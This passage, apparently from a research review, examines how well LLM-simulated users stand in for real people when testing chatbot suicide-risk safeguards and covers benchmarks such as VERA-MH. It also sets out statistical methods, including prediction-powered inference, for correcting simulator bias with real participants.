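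More realistic instructions helped the prompted simulator somewhat. Suh and colleagues started conversations with a real user's first message and added traits such as impatience. In an automated comparison on 1,024 real conversations, assistants trained with these simulators beat the original assistant 59.9% and 61.3% of the time, up from 55.4% with plain prompting. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. A larger fine-tuned simulator raised this to 75.0%, but a larger prompted simulator brought no significant gain. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that more capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. However, the automated comparison favours the fine-tuned simulator because the test conversations come from WildChat, as does the simulator's training data. The study with people doesn't have this bias, but it covered only writing tasks and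 small assistants.

### Clicks and trust in an answer

A crisis referral also depends on behaviour outside the conversation, such as where users look and tap. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested whether models can predict such behaviour. It used 12 real design studies in which 3,431 people saw images such as web pages or app screens and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, got the same images and tasks and a list of elements to choose from, then predicted how a group of such people would distribute their clicks.

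The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of the 45 tasks. The predicted distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53% of tasks. People clicked on an average of 9.0 different elements per task, compared with 5.4 in the predictions. When the model played one person at a time, nearly every simulated person clicked on the same element despite having different personas. Neither GPT-5.2 nor more detailed personas made the predicted clicks significantly more accurate.

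The model often didn't reproduce people's mistakes, such as confusing two similar labels or clicking on a banner that the model mostly ignored. A team would be looking for this kind of mistake if it wanted to know whether users mistake its crisis banner for an advertisement. The researchers work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing designs with people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the match in 71% of tasks suggests a model could help check a design's most obvious path before a test with real users.

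Users must also decide whether to trust what an assistant tells them. In *Rel-A.I.*, an experiment published in 2025, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They then chose between using the answer and looking it up themselves. Wang and Hu repeated the experiment in October 2026 with language models as the participants (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, 2026). They compared the results for 15 combinations of five subjects and three levels of confidence. Anyone can download the models they used, which were mostly from 2024, and none was among the strongest available.

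The most accurate model, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat with another 50 people would differ from the original by about 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-72B missed by an average of 30.9 points, but it put the 15 combinations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. That order is easy to get right because people rely much more on confident answers than on hesitant ones, regardless of the subject. A rule that ignored the subject and used only people's average for each level of confidence would reach 0.94.

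The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, greatly exaggerated how much the subject of a question affects reliance. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it in 90.1% of cases for college mathematics and 83.3% for law, while the model did so in 55.2% and 1.8%. A team using this model could correctly conclude that confident wording increases reliance, but would wrongly conclude that users almost never accept a confident legal answer without checking it.

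## Simulated users in tests of suicide-risk safeguards

Simulated users are most useful in tests of suicide-risk safeguards, where real participants are hard to recruit and could come to harm. But an inaccurate simulation is also most harmful here, because a team that trusts it could release a safeguard that fails people who need it.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, a US mental healthcare company, developed it and lets anyone use the code. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has three steps.

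First, a language model talks with the chatbot while playing one of 100 personas, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each persona has a disclosure level, which sets how openly it talks about suicidal thoughts, and other characteristics such as age, social isolation and a recent trigger. The developers assigned these characteristics randomly and independently, so the set covers many combinations but doesn't reflect how common each one is among real users. The model plays each persona twice, for up to 30 turns, and may leave early if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers added instructions about style.

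Second, a judge model scores each conversation against a rubric with five parts.

| Part of the rubric | What the chatbot should do | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notice statements that suggest suicidal thoughts | It ignores such a statement |
| Confirms risk | Ask clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts or safety | It never asks |
| Guides to human care | Offer crisis resources and encourage contact with other people | It gives no crisis resource when the user needs one |
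| Supportive conversation | Validate the user's feelings without reinforcing suicidal thinking | It blames or shames the user |
| Follows AI boundaries | Remind the user of AI's limits and avoid harmful content | It gives information about suicide methods |

The judge model answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each part. The first failure it finds determines whether that part is rated "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A part with no failures is rated "best practice", and if the user shows no sign of risk, the rating is "not relevant". In the third step, the software adds up the ratings across all 200 conversations. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

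VERA-MH tests only the text the chatbot writes, not pop-ups or handoffs to human staff. So it could test the assistant's reply in the invented crisis referral but not the banner below it.

### Agreement about the chatbot's replies

Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten personas. Three language models each played every persona with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro), which gave 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation with the same rubric as the judge model. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

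The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. The judge model, GPT-4o, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't mean that it was better than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some of the quirks of individual raters and is therefore easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

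The judge models were less reliable on the most serious failures. The four judges matched between 77% and 85% of the ratings where a majority of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The clinicians had trouble with these cases too. When two of them disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because changing one answer can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

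Spring Health employed both the researchers and all six clinicians. The clinicians had trained together on the rubric and got feedback during the study, so outside clinicians might agree less. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for repeating the study with clinicians from elsewhere.

The test did expose a clear weakness in the chatbots. They failed to notice signs of risk in only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings for detection, but in 53% of the ratings for "confirms risk", they failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. A developer can act on this without knowing how typical the simulated users were, because a real person could have written the same messages and the chatbot should have asked about suicidal thoughts and safety. However, the 53% depends on which personas the test includes and how they behave, so it doesn't show how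 often a chatbot would fail to ask real users these questions.

### Did the simulated users play their parts?

After reading each conversation, the clinicians also judged how high the simulated user's risk was and how openly the user had disclosed it. Bentley and colleagues left out of this part the answers of one clinician who had helped write the personas. The other clinicians didn't know what the persona specified.

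Of the clinicians' 208 risk ratings, 71.6% matched the intended level. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the simulated user seemed to be at lower risk than intended. This can distort a test of detection if the team scores it against the persona's intended risk level. Suppose 100 personas are at risk, but 20 of the conversations never show it. A classifier that flags 72 of the other 80 catches 90% of the visible cases but only 72% by the persona labels. The judge model in VERA-MH avoids this error because it rates what appears in the conversation. However, the 20 conversations would then drop out of the score, leaving the test with fewer at-risk users than planned.

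The disclosure level matched in only 36.5% of 178 ratings, while random guessing among the three levels (low, moderate and high) would have matched about a third of the time. Some of the mismatches may reflect differences between clinicians, and most were off by only one level. But a team that reports results for "users who only hint" should first check that those users did only hint, because such users are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise and are also hard for models to simulate. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) reported that an even earlier set of simulated users was too direct and forthcoming to be realistic.

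Other simulators have the same difficulty. *PatientAct* (2026) compared four ways of simulating therapy clients, all using GPT-4o. Its method was only slightly better than the others at keeping a consistent character and expressing authentic emotion, which suggests that the existing methods already did both fairly well. The main gap was in how clients share information and push back. A test of a crisis referral depends on these behaviours, since the chatbot has to draw out the risk and then persuade someone who may not want help.

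### What a realism rating measures

Clinicians have also rated how realistic such conversations are. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking validation, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played these users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 patients with alcohol use disorder in 369 sessions with chatbots and comparison conditions.

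| Study | Raters | What they rated | Average realism, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues, 2025 | 15 clinicians | Early VERA-MH conversations | 4.1 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 5 clinicians | Later VERA-MH conversations | 3.4 for the mental health problem, 2.9 for the way of communicating |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 clinicians | 488 exchanges | 4.15 |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 6 professionals and 3 students | 30 first sessions | 3.77 |

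Weilnhammer and colleagues' raters called 1% of the exchanges "clearly artificial" and said 44% read as genuine. They rated the chatbot's behaviour turn by turn, while Bentley and colleagues' clinicians read whole conversations. The clinicians complained mostly about repetition, which is hard to notice in one exchange. The scales and questions also differed, so the table can't show which simulator is best.

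None of these ratings shows that simulated users behave as real ones do. A clinician who finds a conversation believable judges that a person could have written it. The simulation's accuracy depends on how often real people would write something like it, and clinicians cannot judge that from a single conversation.

In an invented example, an assistant asks at-risk users directly whether they are thinking about suicide and gives a helpline number to everyone who says yes. Among real users, 50% say yes, 30% deny it and 20% leave. Among simulated users, 90% say yes and 10% deny it. Every simulated conversation might look genuine to a clinician, because real people also give both answers. But the assistant gives the number to 90% of the simulated users and only 50% of the real ones. Simulated users who sounded stilted but said yes half the time would give a better estimate of how many real users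 get the number.

Clinicians also know some kinds of conversation better than others. Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their own realism ratings, because nobody has established what the conversations should resemble. Clinicians may compare them with therapy sessions, although people are usually much more direct with chatbots than with therapists. Clinicians also rarely meet people who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

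Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, so these users were not meant to be typical. This is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often they happen. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply and replaced it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. A chatbot's safety score can therefore depend on the exact wording of one message, which is a reason to want simulated users who write like real users.

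Steenstra and colleagues tried to make behaviour more realistic by giving each simulated patient a changing inner state. After every chatbot message, the model playing the patient updated ten scores, such as hopelessness and craving for alcohol, before replying. To check the personas, the researchers had the model fill in clinical questionnaires as each patient. The answers closely matched the personas, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the model's instructions included the hopelessness score, so this check shows that the model can follow a description, not that real people who fit the description talk or act that way.

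The model also generated a journal for the week after each session and determined whether the patient had relapsed, dropped out of therapy or attempted suicide. Raters found the journals and these events more realistic than anything else they rated, at 4.27 out of 5, though one thought a patient's dialogue sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". The plausibility of a suicide attempt after a cruel session is weak evidence about what a real patient would do, because even known risk factors barely predict who will attempt suicide. A team can use the simulated attempts to find conversations that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't use them to estimate how many people a chatbot would harm.

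### The same scenarios with psychiatrists and with simulated patients

A stronger test runs the same scenarios with people and with models, then compares the results. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues did this at Google in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026). They trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with simulated patients to conduct a first psychiatric interview. They then compared it with the untrained version in 60 scenarios, which included acute crises. Psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists scored the interviews without knowing which version had conducted them. The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60.

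Schmidgall and colleagues then replaced the people in two stages. First, a judge model scored the interviews in which psychiatrists had played the patients. Then the researchers reran the scenarios with simulated patients, and the judge model scored the new interviews. The table gives the standardised gain from training, which is the average gain divided by how much the gains varied between scenarios. The last column shows how closely the order of the scenarios, ranked by gain, matched the order in the all-human version, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

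| Who played the patients | Who scored the interviews | Standardised gain | Match with the all-human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 | |
| Psychiatrists | Judge model | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| Simulated patients | Judge model | 2.11 | 0.09 |

All three versions showed a benefit from training, but the fully simulated one made the standardised gain look three times as large. The judge model caused much of this inflation, and the simulated patients added to it. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the average gain was 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and 0.34 when the patients were simulated.

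The simulation was almost useless for showing where training had helped. The match was 0.09, so a team using the simulation to pick the scenarios that still needed work would have done little better than choosing at random. Chance probably explains part of the low match. The psychiatrists played each scenario only once with each version of the model, so two all-human runs would not have matched perfectly either. Even when the judge scored the same interviews as the psychiatrists, the match was only 0.40.

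The trained model's interviews also differed in length, typically taking 60 turns with psychiatrists but only 16 with simulated patients, while the untrained model took 8 with both. The interviews with simulated patients may have been shorter because those patients gave up information too easily, but the two set-ups also used different interfaces, and the study didn't separate the two effects. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a patient simulator as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what evidence an interviewer can get and how much effort that takes.

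The trained model had also practised with this patient simulator, and a judge from the same model family had scored its practice interviews, so it may have learned to suit both, which would inflate the gain further. Suh and colleagues found the same problem with writing assistants. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, however, enough of the improvement carried over for psychiatrists to notice it. Evidently, an inaccurate simulator can be good enough for training even if it can't be used to measure the result.

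This matters for the study's safety figures, which come only from simulated patients. The study used 256 scenarios meant to provoke mistakes, many with patients who concealed a crisis. The trained model failed to send someone in acute danger to urgent care in 12.9% of the scenarios, and the untrained model failed in 30.5%. The comparison with psychiatrists makes it reasonable to believe that training reduced such failures, but it gives no reason to trust the 12.9% figure or to assume that the scenarios the model passed are safe.

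Schmidgall and colleagues measured how far a simulation departs from psychiatrists' role-play of patients, so the gap between simulated and real patients could be larger or smaller. They note that psychiatrists may present symptoms in a tidy, textbook way, and they want the next tests to use professional actors and real patients.

### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Companies have begun to study real conversations about suicide. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a judge model flagged 800 of them as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these, and clinicians who reviewed the rest found 80 more that were high risk. If all 456 were truly high risk, the classifier caught 85%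 of the known cases, but this figure leaves out any cases that both it and the judge model missed. A simulation alone can't provide this estimate of detection among one product's real users, but the study doesn't show whether simulated users would have produced the same figure.

*The Average Patient* (November 2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people, using questionnaires including the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression and scores each answer from 0 to 3. Two people can both score 9 even if one has every symptom occasionally, including thoughts of death or self-harm, and the other has three symptoms nearly every day and no such thoughts. The study therefore compared simulated patients' answers to each question with those of real respondents who had the same total. It found a deviation that the distribution of total scores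 didn't reveal. A simulation can include the right number of severely depressed patients and still get their particular symptoms wrong.

That study covers questionnaire answers, not conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), also from November, tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers, but it too relied on clinicians to judge realism, with 24 ratings in total. Its method usefully avoids predicting what a teenager would do. When the chatbot suggests outside help, for example, the researchers continue copies of the conversation with different responses from the teenager to see how the chatbot handles each one. To calculate an overall failure rate, a team would still need to know how often real teenagers respond in each way.

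Bentley and colleagues name tests on real conversations as a next step for VERA-MH, but none of these studies compares matched simulated and real conversations about suicide. Such a comparison would start with chatbot conversations in which real people disclosed suicidal thoughts, used with their consent. A researcher would write a persona for each person from information collected before the conversation, such as a questionnaire. Dou and colleagues drew their profiles from the conversations themselves, which was a weakness. A model would then play each persona with the same version of the chatbot that the person used.

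The researcher would compare the two sets of conversations as a whole, as Liu and colleagues did for everyday chats. Their framework covers length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, identity, knowledge and errors. A suicide test would need more specific measures, such as how many messages people send before first hinting at suicidal thoughts, how many people deny these thoughts when the chatbot asks, and how many leave after a referral. It should also compare how often the chatbot fails in each set. If 40% of real users deny having suicidal thoughts, 300 conversations of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference between real and simulated users to within about 8 percentage points. Comparing two random halves of the real conversations would show how much difference to expect from chance.

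People who consent to share such conversations may be more open than those who don't, which limits what this comparison can show. A researcher could partly address this by asking for permission before participants start using the chatbot, instead of after a conversation that went well or badly.

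## Combining simulated and real participants in one estimate

A team that has both real conversations and simulations of the same people can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it from the result of a much larger simulation. Without that correction, enlarging the simulation reduces random error but leaves the simulator's average error in the estimate.

### Why more simulations don't remove the bias

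Suppose a team has a model play people deciding whether to contact a helpline, and counts how many do. Part of the error in the result is chance, which shrinks as the team runs more simulations. The rest is bias, the gap between the share the model would give after endless runs and the true share among people. The average squared error is

bias² + s²/N

where N is the number of simulations and s² is the variance of a single simulated answer. Only the second term depends on N.

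*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is too narrow to include the true share. With 10,000, a standard 95% interval would run from about 59% to 61%, so the team would be very confident in a wrong number. Large gaps occur in practice. In the customer-service test by Seshadri and colleagues, the calibration error for US participants as a whole was 15.1 points.

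Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues that well-calibrated models could replace human data in many studies. But Yang's theorem includes a squared bias term that more training data does not remove for a given type of model. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses.

Using several models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of their error variance, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country and cancelled out in comparisons between countries, but the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for single countries to 16.6 for comparisons.

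Human data helped more. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' results for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. When the correction came from unrelated questions instead, the error rose to 24.6 points.

### Replacing people or correcting the simulation

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for using simulated participants. In the first, which it calls the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, often after improving the prompt or training the model further, and then use the model in place of people in a related setting. In the second, statistical calibration, researchers assume that the model makes errors, measure them against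 real people's answers and adjust the estimate.

Replacing real participants with simulated ones requires two strong assumptions. The model's training data must not include the scenarios researchers want to draw conclusions about, because a model that has memorized published results will match them better than it predicts answers to new questions. This is hard to verify, since companies typically don't disclose what they trained their largest models on. The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

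For example, suppose that 60% of people would call a helpline with either version of a referral, and that a model predicts 90% of individual decisions correctly for each version. If all its errors with version A are wrong predictions that someone will call, it predicts a 70% call rate. If all its errors with version B are wrong predictions that someone won't call, it predicts 50%. The simulation then shows a 20-point difference between the versions when the true difference is zero.

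Researchers could rule this out only with the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore reserve the heuristic approach for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of many designs to test with people. They cite a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A team relying on such a simulation would often conclude that a reworded referral works better when it makes no difference.

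Using simulations for exploration has limits too, because they are least reliable for small effects. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both misses were among the smaller effects. A gain of a few percentage points from a new wording is likely to be a small effect.

Calibration doesn't require an accurate model, but it does assume that the real and simulated participants come from the same population, that nobody trained the model on the real participants' answers, and that there are enough real participants to measure the model's error reliably.

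### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference. Here is how it could work in an invented test of a crisis referral.

1. The team collects a short questionnaire from 10,200 people at risk and has a model simulate each of them. It picks 200 of them at random for a test with the real assistant.
2. Among the 10,000 people who were not picked, 75% of the simulations contact the helpline.
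3. Among the 200 who were picked, 74% of the simulations contact it, but only 62% of the real people do. The simulation is therefore 12 points too high.
4. The team subtracts 12 from 75 and estimates that 63% of people at risk would contact the helpline.

This works because the 200 people are a random sample of the 10,200, so the simulation's bias should be about the same for them as for everyone else, and it cancels out whether it is 2 points or 40.

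The same calculation can start from the real people. Their result was 62%, but the simulations suggest that they were slightly less likely to call than the larger group (74% against 75%), so the team adds 1 point. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply this adjustment by a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average of the large group − simulated average of the people tested)

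Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulations. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, so the team can choose the one with the smallest variance.

The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's real answer and the simulation of that same person. Let n be the number of real people, N the number of additional people whom the team only simulates, and σ² the variance of real answers. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

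(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

Without simulations, the variance would be σ²/n, so the effective sample size is n divided by the expression in the second pair of brackets. For n = 200, N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5, that is 200 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.98), or about 265. The table gives results for other values.

| Correlation between a person and their simulation | Effective sample size with 1,000 extra simulations | With 10,000 | With an unlimited number |
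|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 216 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 253 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 338 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 615 | 971 | 1,053 |

If about 60% of people contact the helpline, 200 real people alone give a margin of error of 6.8 points. Adding simulations reduces it to 5.9 points at a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.1 points at 0.9. Simulations beyond the first thousand or so add little unless the correlation is very high.

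The weight matters most when the simulation is poor. If real and simulated answers vary equally and ρ is 0.3, the original method with λ = 1 would give the 200 people an effective sample size of about 141, which is worse than using no simulations. The best weight would give 219.

According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a large set of simulations reduces the number of real people a trial needs by a fraction of about ρ². At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a trial that would otherwise need 354 people per group would need about 266.

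### How much the simulations add in practice

The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. A study of two large social surveys gained up to 14%. By the formula above, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. Crisis behaviour may be even harder to predict because it depends so much on the situation.

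Bias can also limit the gain when the outcome is yes or no. If 60% of real people contact the helpline and 75% of their simulations do, the correlation between the two is at most 0.71, even if the simulation of every real caller also calls. At that correlation, adding simulations to a study of 200 people gives an estimate at most as precise as one from about 400 real people. A team can partly avoid this limit by running each person's simulation several times and using the share of runs that end in a call. Averaging over runs also removes some of the random variation.

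A mixed-subjects design uses the same mathematics to divide a budget between real and simulated participants. If a real participant costs $200 and a simulation costs $1, a team with $40,000 could test 200 people and run no simulations. At a correlation of 0.5, it would do better to test 192 people and run 1,600 simulations, 192 of them matched to the people tested. The effective sample size would then be about 246. At a correlation of 0.2, the best mix would raise the effective sample size to only about 202, which would hardly justify the extra work.

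The method doesn't make it easier to show that a failure is rare. If none of 299 real participants experiences a failure, their answers don't vary, so the data provide no evidence that the simulation predicts who would have one. The calculated weight is then zero, and the team has only the bound from the 299 people.

### Who has to be simulated

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the data this method needs as a small sample with both real outcomes and predictions, and a much larger sample with predictions alone. A team with 200 real people and 10,000 personas must therefore also simulate each of the 200 individually, using the kinds of information it also has about the 10,000. If it matched the 200 with random personas instead, the real and simulated outcomes would be uncorrelated and the simulations would add nothing.

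The large group also has to come from the population of interest, so VERA-MH's randomly assembled personas, for example, don't qualify. Collecting real profiles can cost more than running the simulations. At the rates of suicidal thoughts that Glasner and colleagues found among online participants, a team would have to screen roughly 50,000 to 78,000 adults to find 10,200 people at risk.

The correction fails if the real participants differ from the population in ways that affect the simulator's error. Suppose the simulator overestimates helpline use by 5 points among people who have told someone about their suicidal thoughts, and by 30 points among those who have told nobody. If the second group makes up a fifth of people at risk, the average error is 10 points. A team that recruits only from the first group would subtract only 5 points, and its estimate would be 5 points too high however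 many people it tested. The team could give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only if it had recruited some people from each.

A correction that works for the whole population can also make the estimates for some groups worse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a survey study in which an overall correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. A team that wants separate results for teenagers therefore has to measure the error on teenagers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes using predictions selectively, because adding them can make an estimate less precise if they are good for some people and poor for others.

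### How many people is a model worth?

Prediction-powered inference needs answers from real people to the question being studied. Huang and colleagues developed a method for questions that no real person has answered, as long as researchers have human answers to many similar questions.

For each old question, the researchers calculate a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. When k is small, the intervals are wide and nearly always contain it. As k grows, they narrow around the model's own average and begin to miss the human one. For 95% confidence, the researchers choose the largest k at which the intervals miss the human average on no more than 2.5% of the questions, at that k and at every smaller one. The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are themselves estimates, so the check can fail to detect about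 half of the misses. The researchers then use that many simulated answers for the new question.

The result also measures how good the model is. Huang and colleagues compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. They imagine a pool of real people inside the model, with someone from the pool answering each question. If the pool contains 50 people, asking 10,000 times only reveals more precisely what those 50 think. The method deliberately widens the intervals, so the researchers estimate the size of the pool by dividing k by the widening factor, which was 2 in their experiments.

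They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions about social and political opinions in the United States, GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people. On 412 maths questions for school pupils, no model was worth more than about 20 people. For a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error is about 13 points with 58 people and about 22 points with 20. Newer models may do better, but neither margin would be small enough to detect a 10-point improvement in a referral.

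These numbers apply to one model, one way of prompting it and one family of questions. To calculate such a number for crisis referrals, a team would need results from many earlier referrals tested with real users, which few teams are likely to have. The 95% also holds on average across similar questions, so the method could fail without warning on an unusual new design.

### Checks for a synthetic panel

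In September 2026, Tigre and Souto published a set of checks for panels of simulated consumers. They distinguish panels that represent the wrong people from panels that represent the right people but give the wrong answers. Reweighting can correct for too many young city dwellers in a panel, but not for simulated city dwellers being keener to buy than real ones.

| Check | Good enough to continue | Continue with caution | Abandon the panel |
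|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel's effective size left after reweighting it to match the real population | Over 10% | 1% to 10% | Under 1% |
| Lowest rank correlation between different models' results for subgroups | Over 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| Slope relating real answers to simulated ones, where 1 is ideal | 0.5 to 1.5 in every subgroup | | Outside this range, or reversed, for that subgroup |

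The first two checks are cheap because they need no human answers to the question. For the same reason, they can rule a panel out but can't show that it is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by warmth towards the Democratic Party. But simulated Democrats' average rating was 90 out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and 55 with Falcon-40B, compared with 73 among real Democrats. The thresholds are working defaults that the paper's experiments did not validate.

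A panel of simulated participants can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. In a study of grocery purchases, simulated copies of about 2,000 people bought products 43.1% of the time, and the real people did so 44.1% of the time. The slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 in every age and income group. When Tigre and Souto used the same data to predict the purchases of high-income customers alone, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28.

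If real answers reveal a bias, the team may be able to correct it, but Tigre and Souto's correction requires a list of everyone the team invited, including those who did not respond. They tested it by hiding some of the real answers in existing data. When the chance of a missing answer depended only on known characteristics, the correction was almost exact. When that chance depended on the answer itself, ratings on a 100-point scale were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. This is a serious problem for crisis referrals, because people who ignored the helpline may also ignore the follow-up survey. In the Koko trial, more than half of the users never answered the follow-up survey.

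Tigre and Souto found no minimum number of real participants that is enough for every study. The number depends on the response rate, how much people's answers vary and which groups the team wants to report on. They also don't promise that a corrected estimate will be more precise than one from the real participants alone. In their own earlier method, the correction for wrong answers cancelled out algebraically, so the estimates had looked accurate mainly because they relied on the real participants' average.

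### When the data are whole conversations

Survey respondents can all get the same question, but a conversation changes with each reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, uses the same simulator and instructions for every assistant it tests, but the simulated user's messages still depend on what the assistant writes. A team therefore has to compare real and simulated conversations by their outcomes, such as whether the assistant asked about suicide or whether the user opened the helpline link, rather than message by message.

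The correlation between these outcomes may be low because the conversations soon diverge. In *KnowSim* (2026), people working on maths questions took an average of 8.6 turns, while simulators with simple prompts stopped after 3.1. Matching people's writing style isn't enough to prevent this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) gave a simulator examples of real messages, which raised its similarity in style from 0.88 to 0.97 out of 1. The simulated conversations still developed differently from real ones, so the main causal test replayed real participants' messages.

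Chance also affects both sides of a conversation, so one simulation per person is a noisy prediction, and a team should average several runs for everyone. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) simulated three conversations for each description of a user and reported, among other results, how well the best of the three matched the real one. Picking the best match is reasonable for studying what a simulator can do, but it would invalidate a correction, because people who had no real conversation have nothing to match against.

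Which errors the correction removes also depends on who scores the conversations. If a judge model scores both the real and the simulated ones, subtracting the difference removes the simulator's bias but leaves the judge's. If clinicians score the real conversations and the judge scores simulations of the same people, the difference includes both errors, so subtracting it removes both. Simulated conversations that share a prompt or a memory may not be independent. Tigre and Souto recommend disclosing this and keeping such conversations together when splitting the data.

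The biggest difficulty comes when the assistant changes. Simulated users may be wrong about version B in a different way than they were about version A, so a correction measured with version A may not work for version B. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a simulator on past conversations can make this worse. Developers often label each conversation after it ends, for example as one with a frustrated user, and train the simulator to reproduce the label. But the old assistant may have caused the frustration, so a simulator told to play a frustrated user could act frustrated even when a better assistant gives it no reason to.

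*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a simulator whose success rates came closer to people's than those of earlier methods, but does not test whether the simulator ranks several assistants correctly. A team that updates its assistant every month needs new conversations with real people every month until someone shows that a correction carries over from one version of the assistant to the next.

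## Deciding when simulated users are acceptable

Few companies will run monthly tests with people at risk of suicide, so a team has to decide which questions it can answer with simulated users alone. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different questions in mind.

### The dispute over replacing people

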